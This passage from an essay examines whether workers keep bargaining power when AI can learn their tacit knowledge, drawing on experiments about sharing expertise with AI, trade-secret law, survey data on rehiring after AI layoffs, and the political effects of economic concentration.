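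Drago and Laine also use "tacit knowledge" more broadly than Polanyi did, to mean anything that one person can see but society as a whole can't, such as neighbours' complaints that their street has no coffee shop. Anyone could write that down in a sentence, and it stays local only until somebody has a reason to collect it. This makes it a rather weak basis for bargaining power.

Their answer is to give people AI of their own. They planned to train language models on an individual's knowledge and align them with that person, who could then hand over more and more work while still steering the AI and keeping what it earned. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to build such models. According to *Luke Drago*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Workshop Labs recently joined Thinking Machines, an AI developer, and Drago now works there. The move might give the idea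 more resources, but it also makes a project for spreading power more widely dependent on a larger company's priorities.

A more basic difficulty with the plan is that training a model on what the account manager knows requires recording it, and other people can copy a record. Her employer might demand access to the model as a condition of her job. Even without the weights, the employer could save the model's answers and train another model on them. She now gives much of her advice by telephone, which leaves no record, but a personal model that wrote to clients for her would produce a new example of her judgement with every message.

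Owning the model would still help her if she worked for herself, because nobody could order her to hand it over and she could use it to look after more clients. To benefit, an employee would need a contract or a law that stopped her firm from learning from the model's output.

### Whether workers will share what they know

Employers have already begun to collect such records. One example is the software company whose support tool learned from its best workers' chats. At Meta, staff reacted angrily to an initiative to collect their activity for training AI, which a news headline described as tracking their keystrokes and clicks. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the Meta case and reports an experiment on whether workers would agree to share their expertise if asked.

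The participants were 61 office professionals recruited online, all college-educated and working full-time in management, sales, human resources or marketing. Each worked through a realistic problem. The salespeople, for instance, had a client who wanted a bigger renewal discount than they were authorized to approve. All participants wrote down their decision and their reasons, and discussed both with two simulated colleagues. A language model then turned all this into reusable lessons, which the participants could correct.

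The researchers asked half of the participants whether other professionals in an organisation could reuse the material, and the other half whether AI systems could. Thirty of 31 agreed to share with humans, but only 23 of 30 agreed to share with AI. The difference is statistically significant, though only eight people refused, seven of them in the AI group.

People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them if they shared it (4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 3.1 in the human group). Five of them mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. They also cared more about getting credit and about being able to correct or withdraw what they had shared. Among those who agreed to AI reuse, 87 per cent released their written reasoning but only 65 per cent released their conversations. That difference could be due to chance, and people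 were also wary of sharing their conversations when the recipients were human. If the difference is real, people most often withhold the material an AI agent would need in order to learn how the account manager handles clients.

Still, more than three-quarters said yes to AI. They were paid for a study and had made up their answers about an imaginary workplace, so they had less to lose than they would in their own jobs. They were also free to refuse, whereas Song and colleagues point out that an employer may require staff to contribute, or may collect the data automatically.

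A larger experiment suggests that people are less willing to share their data once they understand how AI developers could use it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a working paper by Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, who showed 971 people one of two videos. One explained that developers can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers, and the other left this out. The researchers then offered participants $10 for permission to share their past answers. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

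Most of the workers whom Cullen and her co-authors surveyed wanted to own their data individually, much as Drago and Laine propose. The Cullen team's model shows why this could leave workers worse off. Suppose two account managers know much the same things, so that either one's records would be worth 100 to the firm and both sets together would be worth 120. If each expects the other to sell, her own records add only 20. If each gets half of what her records add, she receives 10, and the two receive 20 between them. If they bargain as a pair, they can withhold both sets of records and get half of 120, or 60.

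Collective ownership therefore gives workers more leverage, as long as the group includes most of the people who know the same things. A union at the bearings company couldn't stop the firm from buying a model trained on the knowledge of account managers elsewhere. It could better protect what only its members know, such as the habits of particular clients.

### What the law lets her take

The law gives workers some rights over what they know, but mostly while it stays in their heads. British and American courts broadly distinguish an employee's general skill, which she may use in her next job, from her employer's trade secrets, which she may not.

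In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, an English case decided on appeal in 1986, a company that sold fresh chickens from vans sued its former sales manager, who had set up a rival business. He knew the customers, their usual orders, the delivery routes and the prices. The court let him use what he remembered, but said that copying a list of customers before leaving would have been a breach of duty. American law can protect a client list as a trade secret if the firm has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and the list is valuable because competitors don't have it. Brokerage firms used such claims against departing advisers before the Broker Protocol.

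Her contract can also include a non-solicitation clause, which bars her from approaching her old clients for a time, or a non-compete clause, which bars her from working for a rival. Many American states enforce non-compete clauses they consider reasonable, while California enforces almost none. The table shows the account manager's usual position, though details vary by country and contract.

| What she has | Can she use it at a rival firm? | Can her firm use it without her? |
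| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill at choosing parts | Yes, unless a non-compete clause keeps her out | Only if an AI agent or a colleague has learned it |
| The firm's client list | Usually not, if the firm kept it secret | Yes |
| Her memory of clients' habits | Often, if she didn't copy or deliberately memorise it | Only if there is a record |
| Her clients' trust | Yes, if they follow her and no clause prevents it | Only if they accept a replacement |

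An employer normally owns the documents and recordings that its staff produce at work. If a firm records an account manager's calls and trains an AI agent on them, it can keep using her skill after she leaves. She can use it too, but a non-compete clause might stop her from working for a competitor for a year while the agent serves her former clients.

European law puts some limits on how employers capture workers' expertise. Under the European Union's data-protection law, a firm that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for another, so calls recorded to settle disputes may not be available for training AI. A commentary in the newsletter p4sc4l also mentions the right to private life and the EU's AI Act. It concludes that none of these rules clearly prohibits the practice, although several constrain how employers do it.

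### What people ask for when an employer wants them back

An employer that regrets replacing a worker with AI should be in a weak position when it asks her to return. The talent assessment company SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain, about what it calls "AI rebounding". According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), 51 per cent of those replaced with AI and then asked to return wanted a substantial pay rise. Written guarantees of job security mattered to 42 per cent, and 40 per cent wanted to know exactly how the company would use AI in their role. Only 8 per cent would refuse to return whatever the terms. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) adds that 30 per cent of the Americans wanted an apology or some acknowledgement from the company's leaders.

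Reports of the survey differ on what its percentages measure. SmarterArticles gives 19.1 per cent as the share of all American respondents who had been replaced by AI and then asked to return, and 16 per cent as the share across both countries. The headline of Hong's *'AI rebounding'* (2026) presents nearly 20 per cent as a share of American workers replaced by AI, a much smaller group. InternetUA's *Майже кожен п'ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (2026) has a similar headline, but its text matches SmarterArticles. It then applies the 51 and 42 per cent to people who agreed to return, not to everyone an employer asked.

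The fuller accounts suggest that the figure is a share of all respondents. If so, about 197 Americans and 326 people in total had been asked back, and about 166 of them wanted a substantial pay rise. But the result is then hard to believe for the workforce as a whole, because 19.1 per cent of the roughly 160 million people working in the United States would be about 30 million. Job losses on that scale would be obvious in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied, which showed no widespread displacement. Some respondents may have counted a change in their duties as being replaced.

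The 51 per cent figure is more useful as a sign that people would like a rise than as evidence that they would get one. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's estimate that 55 per cent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and its forecast that many will refill the jobs abroad or at lower pay. An employer that can do that doesn't need to meet a former employee's demands.

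Most people who lose their jobs never get the chance to make demands. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that about 5.3 per cent of laid-off staff at the 142 companies whose rehiring data TechSpot mentions eventually returned to their former employer. The figure covers layoffs for any reason. People who still have jobs don't seem to feel very powerful either. *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) describes a Harris Poll survey in which 61 per cent of American employees worried about losing their jobs, up from 48 per cent in 2019, and 52 per cent would take a pay cut for job protection.

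### A few experts and everyone else

Ford's veteran engineers had the kind of leverage that SHL's respondents hoped for, because the company had lost know-how that it couldn't quickly get elsewhere and few people had it. But Ford added only about 350 of these engineers, and it had cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020.

Doing work that AI can't do isn't enough to give someone leverage. If AI does four-fifths of the work at the bearings company and only 20 account managers remain, one who resigns puts five times as many client relationships at risk as before, which ought to help her when she asks for a rise. But 80 of her former colleagues also know the job, and most would presumably take it for less than she is asking. She can hold out for more only if she has something they lack, such as clients who would leave with her.

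Experts can lose their advantage as well. In Ide and Talamàs's model, know-how protects people only if they have more of it than the AI. Ford's veterans help improve the company's AI tools and train its younger engineers, and both make the company less dependent on the veterans. An expert who expects this could ask for a share of the later savings or a guaranteed contract before she teaches anyone, because she will have less to bargain with afterwards. She could also teach slowly. In Cullen and her co-authors' model, workers hold back in this way, which lowers output now and makes the firm's AI worse.

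Most workers are in a weaker position. A firm that wants to know how to calm an angry customer can learn it from any of thousands of people, so one worker gains almost no bargaining power by refusing to share what they know. Workers could still bargain together or rely on rules that apply to everyone, such as limits on recording staff.

### Economic and political leverage

Workers' leverage over an employer comes from what they can withhold. Withholding work can also give them political leverage, though a general strike works only if the economy needs the strikers. Political leverage also comes from votes, courts and the freedom to organise, so a retired account manager with no work to withhold can still vote for a party that promises to raise her pension.

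Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways economic concentration could weaken political leverage. They note that large firms can spend more on lobbying, and they cite research finding that American policy already follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Firms that run AI systems may also control how people search for and read about public affairs. Over a longer period, people might invest less in education if it no longer pays, which could reduce political participation because educated people are more likely to take part. This last possibility is the most speculative, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call it an open question.

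Drago and Laine go further, fearing that powerful people might stop caring about everyone else once they no longer need them. The comparison with oil supports a weaker claim, because some oil-rich states have neglected their people, but Norway has spent decades investing its oil money in a public fund and paying for schools and hospitals. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so its citizens could insist on a share even though the oil industry needed few of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly argue that the political effects of centralisation will depend on whether those with power have to answer for how they use it.

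Tacit knowledge by itself would do little to preserve that accountability. If only a few experts remained hard to replace, firms and governments could pay them well and ignore everyone else, and the experts might not want to object. People whose know-how AI had already learned would have the most to lose. Their best protection would be rights that don't depend on their being useful, and those rights are easier to win while employers and governments still need their work.
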